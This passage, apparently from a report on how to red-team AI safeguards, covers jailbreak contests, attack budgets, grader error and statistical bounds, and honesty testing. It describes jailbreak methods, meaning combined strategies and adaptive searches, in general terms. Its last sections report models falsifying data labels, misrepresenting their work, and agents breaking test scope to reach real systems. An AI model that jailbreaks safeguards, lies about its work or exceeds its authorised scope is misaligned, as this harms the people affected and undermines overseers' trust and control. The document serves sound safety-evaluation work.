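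The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attack per behaviour broke 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten per behaviour broke nearly all of them on most models. Attacks that had worked on the most resistant models carried over best to the others. A static collection can therefore be a severe test if skilled people have just written it. The organisers planned to release the test cases publicly but keep the leaderboard private and update it through later contests, partly so that developers would not just tune their models to known attacks.

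The prizes came to $171,800, or about $86 per contestant and less than $3 per success. Everyone competed for the same prizes, so we can't tell from the results how much difference the money made. Prize money per success is also a poor guide to what an attack costs, because most contestants worked for almost nothing and many successes probably repeated a technique that someone had already found.

The prize rules probably affected what people did. Gray Swan paid for the total number of successes, for speed, and for being first to break a target. Prizes for speed and quantity encourage people to look for easy targets and reuse what works, while prizes for a first success give them a reason to attack the hard ones. In the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, the person with the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200, so contestants had a reason to keep submitting after they succeeded.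 This may explain why submissions against one version of Google's Gemini-2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3% of the time without the PromptGuard filter and 23.8% of the time with it. It is hard to see how the filter could have helped attackers that much, so the two groups of submissions more likely came from different people or from different stages of their work.

An open contest attracts beginners as well as experts, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that some contestants resubmitted attempts in bulk, perhaps by script. Inexperienced attackers and bulk resubmissions both lower the average success rate without making the system any safer. Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 model late, when contestants had already practised on the others, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated o3's failure rate. Contests are therefore a good way to find out whether anyone can break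 a system, but a much worse way to rank systems by average success rate.

Developers who hire testers can tie pay more closely to the claim. Clymer and colleagues, in their example safety case, want each red-teamer to try to maximize the estimated risk. For a claim about the time needed to answer 60 questions, developers could encourage this by paying a daily wage plus a bonus for each useful answer, with larger bonuses for earlier answers. A wage alone would pay testers the same whether they succeeded or stopped trying after the first week.

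### Four kinds of budget

A campaign uses working hours, queries, money and calendar time, and none of these can substitute for the others. A program can make 10,000 queries overnight, whereas a person may think about a single message for an hour. A limit on queries therefore favours people, and a limit on hours favours programs. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing people and programs by their number of attempts. Testers should set a limit for each resource and record how much of it each attacker used.

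The testers' budget should follow from the threat model. If the claim concerns attackers with less than $30,000, testers need at least $30,000 for accounts, computing and other people's techniques. Clymer and colleagues expect red-teamers to watch social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, as real users would. A tester who may use only colleagues' ideas lacks techniques that the attacker in the claim could find or buy.

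Calendar time is often the scarcest part of the budget. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new methods or rerun tests that went wrong.

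Adding people can't fully replace calendar time. Thirty people working for one day put in as many hours as one person working for 30 days, but none of them can spend a second week building on what failed in the first. Even the EU's 20 days would be too short for the biology claim above, which requires up to 30 days of work from a single red-teamer.

Longer campaigns add to wages and can also delay a release. The developer may change the model in the meantime, so that the testers' results apply to a version nobody will use.

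### Can it be broken, or what does breaking it cost?

Researchers disagree about what a campaign should test. Nasr and colleagues ask only whether an attacker can break a defence, because they think a test should measure the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the particular attacker. They accept that making a defence hard to break can provide protection, but only when an attack would need more computing power than anyone has, as with good encryption.

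Clymer and colleagues assume that determined people may eventually get past the safeguards, so they ask how long an attack takes and how many people would give up before succeeding.

The two approaches often give the same verdict. A defence would fail by either standard if a novice could break it by running a published program for a day on computing power rented for a few thousand dollars. But if breaking it takes an expert six weeks, Nasr and colleagues would call it broken, while Clymer and colleagues might find it good enough against novices.

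The effort behind a successful attack matters less if later attackers can reuse the result. If an expert spends six weeks finding a universal jailbreak and it is then posted online, nobody else has to repeat that work. But if each request needs a new attack, or if the developer blocks the technique within a day, later attackers have to redo much of the work. Testers can check this by giving a novice a successful technique and timing how long the novice takes to use it.

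The cost of a successful attack also falls as attacking programs improve and people learn from one another. The report should therefore state when each cost was measured and when the estimate expires. A successful attack remains a counterexample to the safety claim as long as the system stays the same.

Any estimate of how many queries an attack needs also has to include the failures, which the medians from the search attack leave out. Against GPT-5 Mini protected by the PIGuard filter, the median was 82 queries, but the search succeeded in only 49% of scenarios. In the other 51%, it had not succeeded after 800 queries, so the median across all scenarios is above 800.

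Testers should log the time and queries behind each successful attack, even when the claim is that the system can never be broken. A single success within the threat model is enough to disprove that claim, but the effort it took can't be recovered later from a yes-or-no result.

### Testing layers separately and together

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually and in combination. Individual tests show which safeguards are weak and what to repair, while combined tests show what an attacker would face, including problems that appear only when the safeguards interact.

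Testing the model and a filter separately isn't enough to calculate how many attacks get past both, because that depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose the model refuses 90% of a set of attacks and the filter also blocks 90%. If the failures are independent, 1% of the attacks get through. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and if they never miss the same one, none do. Attackers look for inputs that defeat both, so 1% is an optimistic estimate.

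Developers also sell the same model in several forms, and a business customer, for instance, may have weaker filters than a member of the public. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the policy research organisation GovAI, recommends judging the safeguards for each major form rather than once for each model. If the budget allows only one full campaign, the natural choice is the least protected form that an attacker in the threat model could buy. The paper also finds that current evaluations concentrate on the model's own safeguards and leave out others, including access controls and monitoring after release.

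Account bans are the most awkward layer to test. Enforcing them makes the test realistic, but red-teamers then spend much of their time opening new accounts, and the results depend heavily on when each ban happens. The added delays in the example safety case avoid this problem and still give red-teamers a reason to be discreet, because every ban worsens their score. Some ways of replacing a banned account, such as using stolen identity documents, are illegal, so the developer has to rely on expert judgement to assess them.

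Repairs during the campaign cause a similar problem. The hypothetical developer in the example safety case updates its filters every 24 hours with newly discovered jailbreaks. If those updates continue during red-teaming, the target changes daily, and the developer may train the filters on the testers' own attacks. It is simpler to freeze the system for the main campaign and measure repair speed separately.

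### Independence from the developer

A developer's own safety team knows the system best and can start early, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that such teams may have blind spots. They may have helped build the safeguards, and they work for a company that wants to release the product. Outside firms bring experience from other companies' models. Bounty programmes, which pay anyone who reports a flaw, reach people that neither the developer nor an outside firm would think to hire.

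A campaign run by outsiders isn't independent if the developer can choose the attackers, end the work early and decide which results to publish. Charnock and colleagues argue that outside evaluators make it harder for developers to report only their best runs. That benefit depends on the contract, so the developer and the evaluators should agree on the budget, the stopping rule and the right to publish before the first attempt.

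Separating the sponsors from the judges also helps. In Gray Swan's contest, some sponsors were companies whose models were under attack, but the British and American government AI safety institutes coordinated the judging. This gave sponsors less opportunity to dismiss a successful attack.

### Containing the test

A successful test can produce the output that the safeguards are meant to prevent. If red-teamers get useful answers about a biological weapon, both their transcripts and the technique that produced them are dangerous. The version of the model without safeguards is riskier still, because it will answer anyone who can access it.

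Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing precautions from auditors in other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, access only to what each person needs, and records of who opened which files. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may vet testers more thoroughly when giving them more access than real attackers have. Thorough vetting makes it harder to recruit unconventional testers, so a developer could save the most dangerous questions for a small vetted team and give a wider group equally well-guarded but less harmful questions.

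Agents need a different kind of containment, because a successful attack may lead one to delete files or send messages. Gray Swan's agents had only simulated tools, so no real patient's records were at risk. Testers who need more realism can use real software inside a sandbox, a closed environment with little or no connection to outside networks. They should check the sandbox for flaws before the campaign begins, because an agent misbehaving under attack could do damage outside it.

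### A sample plan

The plan below is an example for the biology claim, which is that a novice needs at least 15 days of evasion to get useful answers to 60 of 150 questions and at least 30 days to get useful answers to 120. All the numbers are invented, and a real campaign would adjust them to its own threat model.

| Phase | Target and access | Illustrative budget |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended baseline | The model without safeguards; outputs only | 10 attempts per question (1,500 queries); 2 days |
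| Static set | The whole system; outputs only | 100 known attacks per question (15,000 queries); 3 days |
| Automated adaptive attack | The whole system; outputs and filter scores | 3 runs of 800 queries per question (360,000 queries); 2 weeks |
| Experts | The whole system and each layer; design documents and filter scores | 6 people for 30 working days each; 6 weeks |
| Fresh attackers | As for the experts, but with no sight of earlier results | 6 new people for 30 working days each; 6 weeks |

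The baseline comes first because it can make the rest unnecessary. If the model without safeguards can usefully answer only 40 of the 150 questions, no jailbreak will produce 60 useful answers, and the developer should make an inability argument instead. The static set comes next so that expensive experts don't spend their first week finding flaws it would have exposed in an afternoon.

Before the automated phase, testers should run the attacking program on an older system that people have already broken. If the program can't break that system, its failure against the new one is little evidence that the new system is secure. After the automated phase, experts can start from the program's partial successes. If they use filter scores to find a technique, they should repeat it from an ordinary account, because the claim is about a novice with that kind of account.

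The fresh attackers provide a second trial in Kaur's sense, since they start from scratch. If each team would break 70% of breakable systems, one team's failure cuts the odds that the claim is false to 30% of the original odds. A second, independent failure cuts them to 9% of the original odds. Two teams with similar training will share some blind spots, so the true figure would be higher. It therefore makes sense to recruit the second team from a different background.

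The fresh attackers don't need the experts' results, so both teams can work during the same six weeks. The plan then takes nine weeks (45 working days), more than twice what the EU's code suggests. At $1,000 a day, the two human teams' 360 person-days would cost $360,000 before bonuses. If anyone beats a time limit early, the claim has failed, and the developer can save the rest of the money for the retest after repairs.

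## Scoring the attempts and working out what they support

A finished campaign can leave testers with hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and someone has to decide which ones show a successful attack. Counting too many as successes can make a safe system look broken, and counting too few can hide a technique that an attacker could already use.

### What counts as a success

The easiest rule is to count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, but this can miss harmful answers and count harmless ones. An answer may open with an apology and then give the instructions, or open with "Sure" and give only safety advice. It may also address a different question because the attacker's disguise garbled the request, or sound dangerous but be useless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier findings that many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or unworkable instructions.

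Studies set different thresholds for counting an answer as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had people rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted partial compliance, a 3, as harmful. The raters judged whether the model was trying to comply, so code that would never run could still count. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI study by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), was stricter. It required specific, actionable guidance towards the attacker's goal and, for technical requests, enough detail for an expert to assess its accuracy. It did not check whether the guidance was accurate, so a confident but false recipe could pass this test as well as the first.

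Whether it matters that a recipe wouldn't work depends on the claim. If a developer claims that the model will not try to help, even a recipe that wouldn't work refutes the claim. If the claim is about uplift, an expert has to check whether the recipe would work. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that jailbreaks once made models' answers worse but that this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't count on bad answers for protection.

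To count universal jailbreaks, testers have to grade many answers for each technique, so grading errors can make the count wrong.

### How reliable model graders are

Few teams can read every transcript, so most use a language model as the grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested such graders on the output of real attacks. It put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, using plain repeated requests and four kinds of attack. An automated grader flagged answers as harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of those.

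The team tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Their average accuracy was below 60%. On plain requests, one widely used grader was right about 45% of the time for a small Llama model and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Making the graders stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem, because their scores barely separated harmful answers from harmless ones. Combining several graders did not solve it either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Franco's rule that four of five models must agree can therefore still produce wrong grades.

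These results overstate how badly a grader would do over a whole campaign. The sample contains only answers that one grader had already flagged, so it leaves out the plain refusals that make up most transcripts and are easy to classify. All four graders also date from 2024. The errors still matter, because whether testers report a jailbreak depends on the flagged answers.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* counts 1,437 flagged answers as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. That makes 22% harmful, although the paper swaps the two percentages. If each flagged answer had an independent 22% chance of being a real success, a tester who stopped at the first one would usually be wrong, but ten flagged answers to the same request would have a 92% chance of including at least one real success. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. This helps less if the grader makes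 the same mistake on every answer to a request, so a person should still read some of them.

Best-of-N jailbreaking is especially prone to this problem because false alarms accumulate over thousands of attempts. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved it from the highest success rate of any attack to the lowest. Hughes and colleagues checked their own Best-of-N successes by hand, so the objection applies more strongly to later studies that relied on a model grader than to theirs.

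An adaptive attack can also end up producing answers that the grader wrongly scores as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters did not consistently find answers more harmful as the attacks went on. Testers can reduce this risk by using one grader to guide the attack and a separate one, kept out of the attack, to count successes.

### Correcting for the grader's errors

If testers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the success rate. They need the false-positive rate, which is the share of real failures that the grader marks as successes, and the false-negative rate, which is the share of real successes that it misses. The observed success rate is then

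observed = true × (1 − false negatives) + (1 − true) × false positives.

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed − false positives) / (1 − false positives − false negatives).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for language-model graders. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. If a grader marks 5% of real failures as successes and misses 20% of real successes, an observed success rate of 35% corresponds to a true rate of 0.30/0.75, or 40%.

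The error rates must be estimated from a sample labelled by people, so they are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to choose which answers to label to make that interval as short as possible. If the observed rate is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula in a study of peer review and sets negative results to zero. A corrected rate of zero means only that false positives could explain every apparent success.

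The correction is also unreliable when the grader is bad. If a grader makes each kind of error 45% of the time, the denominator is 0.1, so a mistake of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes a mistake of ten points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability and notes that testers can reuse a grader's error rates from one model on another only if the grader behaves the same way on both.

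Sampling adds error even when the grader is perfect. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%. Small technical choices also affect the measured rate. When the team ran one gradient attack on the same Llama model with several reasonable setups, all with a system prompt, the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

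### FAR.AI's leaderboard study

FAR.AI's July 2026 study is a useful test of these methods because it used large-scale automated grading and found no universal jailbreak for two of the latest models. Timm and colleagues tested whether flagship models could withstand attacks that anyone could assemble from public ideas.

They collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published papers, code and online forums. Twenty-three were basic strategies for presenting a harmful request, 21 were additions such as a persona, 17 changed the form of the text, and six were fixed follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Both sets covered the 23 basic strategies about evenly.

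The target was 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were technical questions, reviewed by outside experts, whose answers would be harmful whatever the asker's motive. The other half were less technical but plainly harmful. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Mini, graded every answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful content it contained, and an answer had to pass all three checks to count.

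Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so Timm and colleagues applied a staged filter separately to each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

A combination that passed the last stage in at least one domain counted as a universal jailbreak. These are the results, with the percentage of combinations that passed in brackets:

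| Model | Random combinations (1,000) | Expert combinations (500) | Average cost per jailbreak in random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The counts understate how much the expert helped, because the expert's set was half the size of the random one. A combination chosen by the expert was about 12 times as likely to work as a random one against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as random search, but more efficiently. Across the ten combinations of model and domain (two models, five domains), those that were easiest for random search also tended to be easiest for the expert, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

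Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. The many successes against Grok and Gemini therefore came from the jailbreak techniques rather than from asking repeatedly.

### How grader error changes the counts

FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the grader. The grader agreed with the final labels on 89% of them, but it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of real failures as successes. These errors matter a lot at a threshold of 75%. The last column below assumes that the grader's errors are independent across requests.

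| Requests on which a technique truly works | Expected score | Chance of at least 54 out of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58% | About 0.2% |
| 90% | 69% | About 17% |
| 100% | 76% | About 67% |

The study describes a universal jailbreak as one that works on 75% of requests. This is misleading, because a technique would actually have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. One that works on 90% would usually fail to count as universal.

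The 50% thresholds in the first two stages leave some room for successes the grader missed, but Timm and colleagues did not adjust the final threshold to account for them. A final threshold of about 58% would have matched a true rate of 75%. They acknowledge that the grader may have missed further jailbreaks, so the counts of 63 and 18 are probably too low.

The problem is worst in biology, where the grader missed a third of the real successes. Even a technique that worked on every biology request would score only 67% on average and have about an 8% chance of passing. This may be part of the reason random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Strong safeguards are probably another part, since the providers' systems blocked at least 80% of the plain biology requests to each model before it answered. Passing was still possible, because the expert's combinations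 had produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

Even the 23.6% is uncertain, because the 600 answers were not a simple random sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Timm and colleagues sampled about equal numbers of answers that the grader had accepted and rejected. According to the final labels, 188 of the 194 accepted answers were real successes, and so were 58 of the 206 rejected ones. If the grader rejects more than half of the answers in a full run, as it probably does when most attacks fail, it would miss a larger share of the real successes. For example, if it accepted 30% of answers and rejected 70%, the same proportions would imply that it misses about 40% of real successes.

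The relabelling may also have made the grader look more accurate than it is. Reviewers blindly rechecked the 84 answers where the grader and the first human label disagreed, and changed 18 labels to match the grader. They did not recheck the answers where the two agreed, so the relabelling could only lower the measured error rates.

Nobody can calculate a miss rate for the Claude and GPT models from this sample, because the final labels include no successes among the 100 answers Timm and colleagues drew from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The first labels included five successes by GPT-5.5, all missed by the grader, but the second look reversed them. Timm and colleagues write that the error rates don't affect the comparison between models. That is plausible for Grok and Gemini, whose miss rates were similar, but they have no miss rate for the models with no successes in the final labels.

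### What zero successes rule out

Suppose n independent attempts, each with the same unknown chance p of success, all fail. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of this, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 failed attempts, the bound is about 0.3%. At that bound, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is again 5%. A test with no successes therefore provides little reassurance against an attacker who will try as many times as the testers did.

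To get useful reassurance, testers have to make many more attempts than the attacker will. To be 95% confident that an attacker's chance of succeeding is at most 10%, they need about 28 clean attempts for every attempt the attacker will make, or about 28,000 for an attacker who makes 1,000. This is expensive for a company defending a chatbot against thousands of people.

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an "attempt" is one random combination of FAR.AI's building blocks, so the bound is on the share of combinations that would pass the filter. With 100 million combinations, a share of 0.3% is 300,000 combinations. The expert's 500 failures give a separate bound of about 0.6% for the combinations this expert would choose.

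Both bounds assume that the grader would recognise a universal jailbreak. If a technique that works on 90% of requests has only a 17% chance of passing, the 0.3% bound rises to about 1.8% for techniques of that strength. The 1.8% figure uses a miss rate taken from other models. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of graders for software agents that handle transactions, concludes that without independent human labels, a 0% rate from a weak grader puts no limit on the true rate. FAR.AI's human labels provide some evidence about the older Claude and GPT models, but not about the two models that topped the leaderboard.

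The bound also doesn't cover new basic strategies. The random combinations all draw on the same 23 basic strategies, so they are much weaker evidence about strategies FAR.AI did not include. Even if the 23 were a random sample of all possible strategies, and none worked, up to 12% of other strategies might still work. But the sample was not random. Most of the 23 came from public sources, so companies may already have trained their models to resist them.

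All of FAR.AI's attacks were static, including those with follow-up messages. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost too much to run on every combination and request, though they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. One they left out was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues published in 2026. Franco's adaptive programs extracted individual harmful answers from Fable 5, which is a weaker result than a universal jailbreak.

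### What the dollar figures measure

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the study, says that the study found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol "below an estimated $14,000". Because of how this figure was calculated, it should not be read as the price of breaking either model. The announcement warns that the leaderboard is "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

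The calculation assumes an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and tests combinations in random order. The expected cost is roughly the price of an attempt, times the number of attempts per combination, times the number of combinations the attacker must try before finding one that works. When testers find none that works, the last number could be infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore use the upper bound that zero successes puts on the share of combinations that work. If that share is no more than about three in 1,000, an attacker must try at least 333 combinations on average, which they calculate would cost $14,200.

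They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would "have to spend at least" this much. That is too strong, because the bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100, which would cost about $4,300 to try.

Missed successes also weaken the bound. If up to 1.8% of combinations truly worked on 90% of requests, an attacker who read the answers himself would need about 55 tries on average, costing roughly $2,400 at the same price per combination.

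The paper gives the same $14,200 figure for every model and domain in which it found no universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, although its formula uses each model's own price per attempt. The figure describes how far the search went, so it should not be used to rank Fable 5 and Sol or to compare their strength across domains.

The static search doesn't cover adaptive attackers. An adaptive attacker might spend more on each technique but need far fewer of them, or might find a kind of attack that isn't in the pool. We can't estimate from the static search whether that would cost $500 or $500,000.

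Where FAR.AI did find jailbreaks, the cost depends heavily on the definition. These are three figures for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain:

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Apparently total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $24 |
| Expected cost of finding one, screening each technique on 8 requests first | $206 |
| Expected cost of finding one, running the full test on every technique | $954 |

The $24 figure comes from the announcement and the others from the paper. The larger figures include the cost of confirming that a technique is reliable, which an attacker who needs just one answer would have no reason to pay. The full test uses 103 requests, which gives it an 80% chance of accepting a technique that works on 85% of requests and a 5% chance of accepting one that works on 75%.

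The two larger figures also include an adjustment for similar jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea are a single weakness, so they raise the estimated cost when successful techniques share many building blocks. This makes sense for a developer, who might fix all ten with one repair, but less so for the attacker they describe, who picks techniques at random and is as likely to hit one of ten similar techniques as one of ten different ones.

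The headline figure of $58 also needs qualifying. The announcement says that $58 bought an attack that worked across every domain, but the study required a universal jailbreak to work in only one. Neither random search nor the expert found one for Grok 4.5 in biology. According to notes on *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, the costs are for API credits, which customers buy to send requests through a program. They exclude the expert's time, the work of building the tools, and the cost of replacing banned accounts.

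The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their formula, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Time to the first success

Money spent is a natural measure for automated attacks, but the time to the first success is usually more informative for human attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older model and more than seven hours in the newer one, about 40 times as long.

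The comparison is fairer than many because the two attacks had similar success rates: 98% of requests on the older model and 89% on the newer one. But the expert broke the older model with a weakness that was already public, while the newer one required a new attack. The 10 minutes for the older model therefore exclude the time someone else spent discovering that weakness. Once the new attack is known, applying it to the newer model might also take only minutes.

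The institute gives one time for each model, so luck could account for some of the gap. As an extreme case, suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute, however long they have worked. The observed times differ by a factor of 42, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of average times would then run from 1.08 to more than 1,600. Real experts' times probably vary less than this, since experts build on what they learn. Testing each model with several experts would make the comparison much more precise.

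Other comparisons in the same report suggest that the differences are real, at least in broad terms. Jailbreaking a single model took five hours of expert time for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of request. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) attributes the improvement to engineering investment rather than to more intelligent models. In the institute's data, models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

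The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the test did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. The 40-fold increase therefore applies to the work of getting past the safeguards, and the risk of harm may not have fallen by the same factor.

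Even the number of hours can be hard to establish. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic divided the calendar into blocks of equal length and counted a red-teamer as active in every block with at least one query. It chose the block length that best matched the hours red-teamers reported in a survey. The red-teamers may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high. Query logs also don't show whether someone spent the time between queries planning or taking a break. Testers who plan to report hours should ask attackers to record them each day.

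### Unfinished attempts and stopping rules

Average times to success, like the medians from Nasr and colleagues' search attack, mislead if they leave out the attackers who never succeeded. Suppose six experts each have up to 30 days. Three succeed, on days 5, 12 and 20, one leaves on day 10 for another job, and two are still trying on day 30. The three who succeeded took about 12 days on average, but that figure leaves out the half of the experts who never succeeded.

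*Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, deals with this by using the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients leave a trial early. The method multiplies together the share of remaining attackers who fail at each point when someone succeeds. In the example, five of six experts get past day 5, three of the remaining four get past day 12, and two of three get past day 20. The estimated share who would still have failed after 30 days is

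5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3 ≈ 42%.

The median time to success is 20 days, longer than the 12-day average among those who succeeded. The expert who left on day 10 counts as evidence up to that day and then drops out of the calculation. This is reasonable if the expert left for reasons unrelated to their progress. But if people leave because they have run out of ideas, those who remain are the more promising attackers, and the method will make the system look weaker than it is.

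The rule for stopping can also bias the result. Suppose a tester stops at the first success and reports one success divided by the number of attempts. If the true chance is 1% per attempt, this estimate will average about 4.7%, because a lucky success on the first or second attempt gives an enormous rate. The tester can remove the bias by continuing until a number of successes fixed in advance, r, which must be at least two. If that takes k attempts, the estimate is

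(r − 1)/(k − 1).

If testers planned to stop at the fifth success and reached it on attempt 401, the unbiased estimate of the success rate is (5 − 1)/(401 − 1), or 1%. If the claim is that nobody can break the system, they can stop at the first confirmed success, because it disproves the claim and they don't need to estimate a rate.

A developer can also bias the result the other way, by stopping when the system looks good. Suppose 0.3% of attacks on a system succeed, and the developer tests it in batches of 1,000. Each batch has about a 5% chance of containing no successful attacks. If the developer makes a small repair after every batch that contains one, and none of the repairs helps, at least one of ten batches still has a 40% chance of containing none. If the developer stops there and reports only that batch, readers will see 1,000 failed attacks and calculate a 95% upper bound as though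 there had been no earlier batches.

Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts before they start and counting every batch. If a repair changes the system so much that the old results no longer apply, they should set a new number of attempts for the repaired version and keep the earlier failures on record. Developers who want to check results before testing ends can use statistical methods designed for repeated checks, which require stronger evidence at each check to keep the overall chance of a false conclusion at 5%.

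## Testing claims about a model's honesty and loyalty

The calculations so far assume that a system responds the same way whether or not someone is testing it. That assumption is reasonable for a filter but riskier for a conduct claim, such as that an assistant will admit its mistakes or stay within its instructions, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Testers of conduct claims also have more trouble deciding what counts as a failure.

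### Knowing what counts as a lie

A tester who attacks a model's refusals can start from a list of questions it should never answer, but nobody has such a list for honesty. "All the tests passed" is an honest report if the assistant ran the tests and a lie if it knows it didn't, so a grader can't judge it from the sentence alone. Loyalty is even harder to test because one user may want an assistant to read a colleague's messages, while another would call that a serious breach.

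Testers can avoid part of the problem by building situations in which they already know the truth. In a simple example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's flagship model, a model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't disclose this in its final answer. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. Users can't tell from these ratios how far to rely on Astra, since a fourfold fall could be from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

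Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also examined Astra for OpenAI. In September 2025, the two companies had together stress-tested training meant to prevent scheming, the secret pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. In the 2026 work, one of Apollo's six test environments was a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no false labels.

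The falsification also depended on the situation. Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Apollo also asked follow-up questions, and in some answers Astra repeated a false claim to a human or withheld a correction. Such questions are worth copying in other tests, because a wrong label is harder to dismiss as an accident if the model stands by it when asked.

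A tester's phrasing may also affect the answer. UK AISI found in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's message affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Testers of an honesty claim should therefore ask the same question neutrally, with a strong hint about the preferred answer, and again after objecting to the model's first reply.

Newer models still have this problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its next pair of models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

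### Pressure from the task

A model can misbehave even without the pressure a hostile user applies in a jailbreak. If it can't finish a task properly, it may still be able to make the task look finished. UK AISI describes a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it used a service on the open internet to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert.

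A more serious incident followed on 28 July 2026, when AI agents in a UK AISI cyber test took action against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A single agent took most of these actions in one sustained effort, so they are not 19 independent failures. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

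According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. Testers should therefore vary difficulty as one kind of pressure and include easy tasks for comparison.

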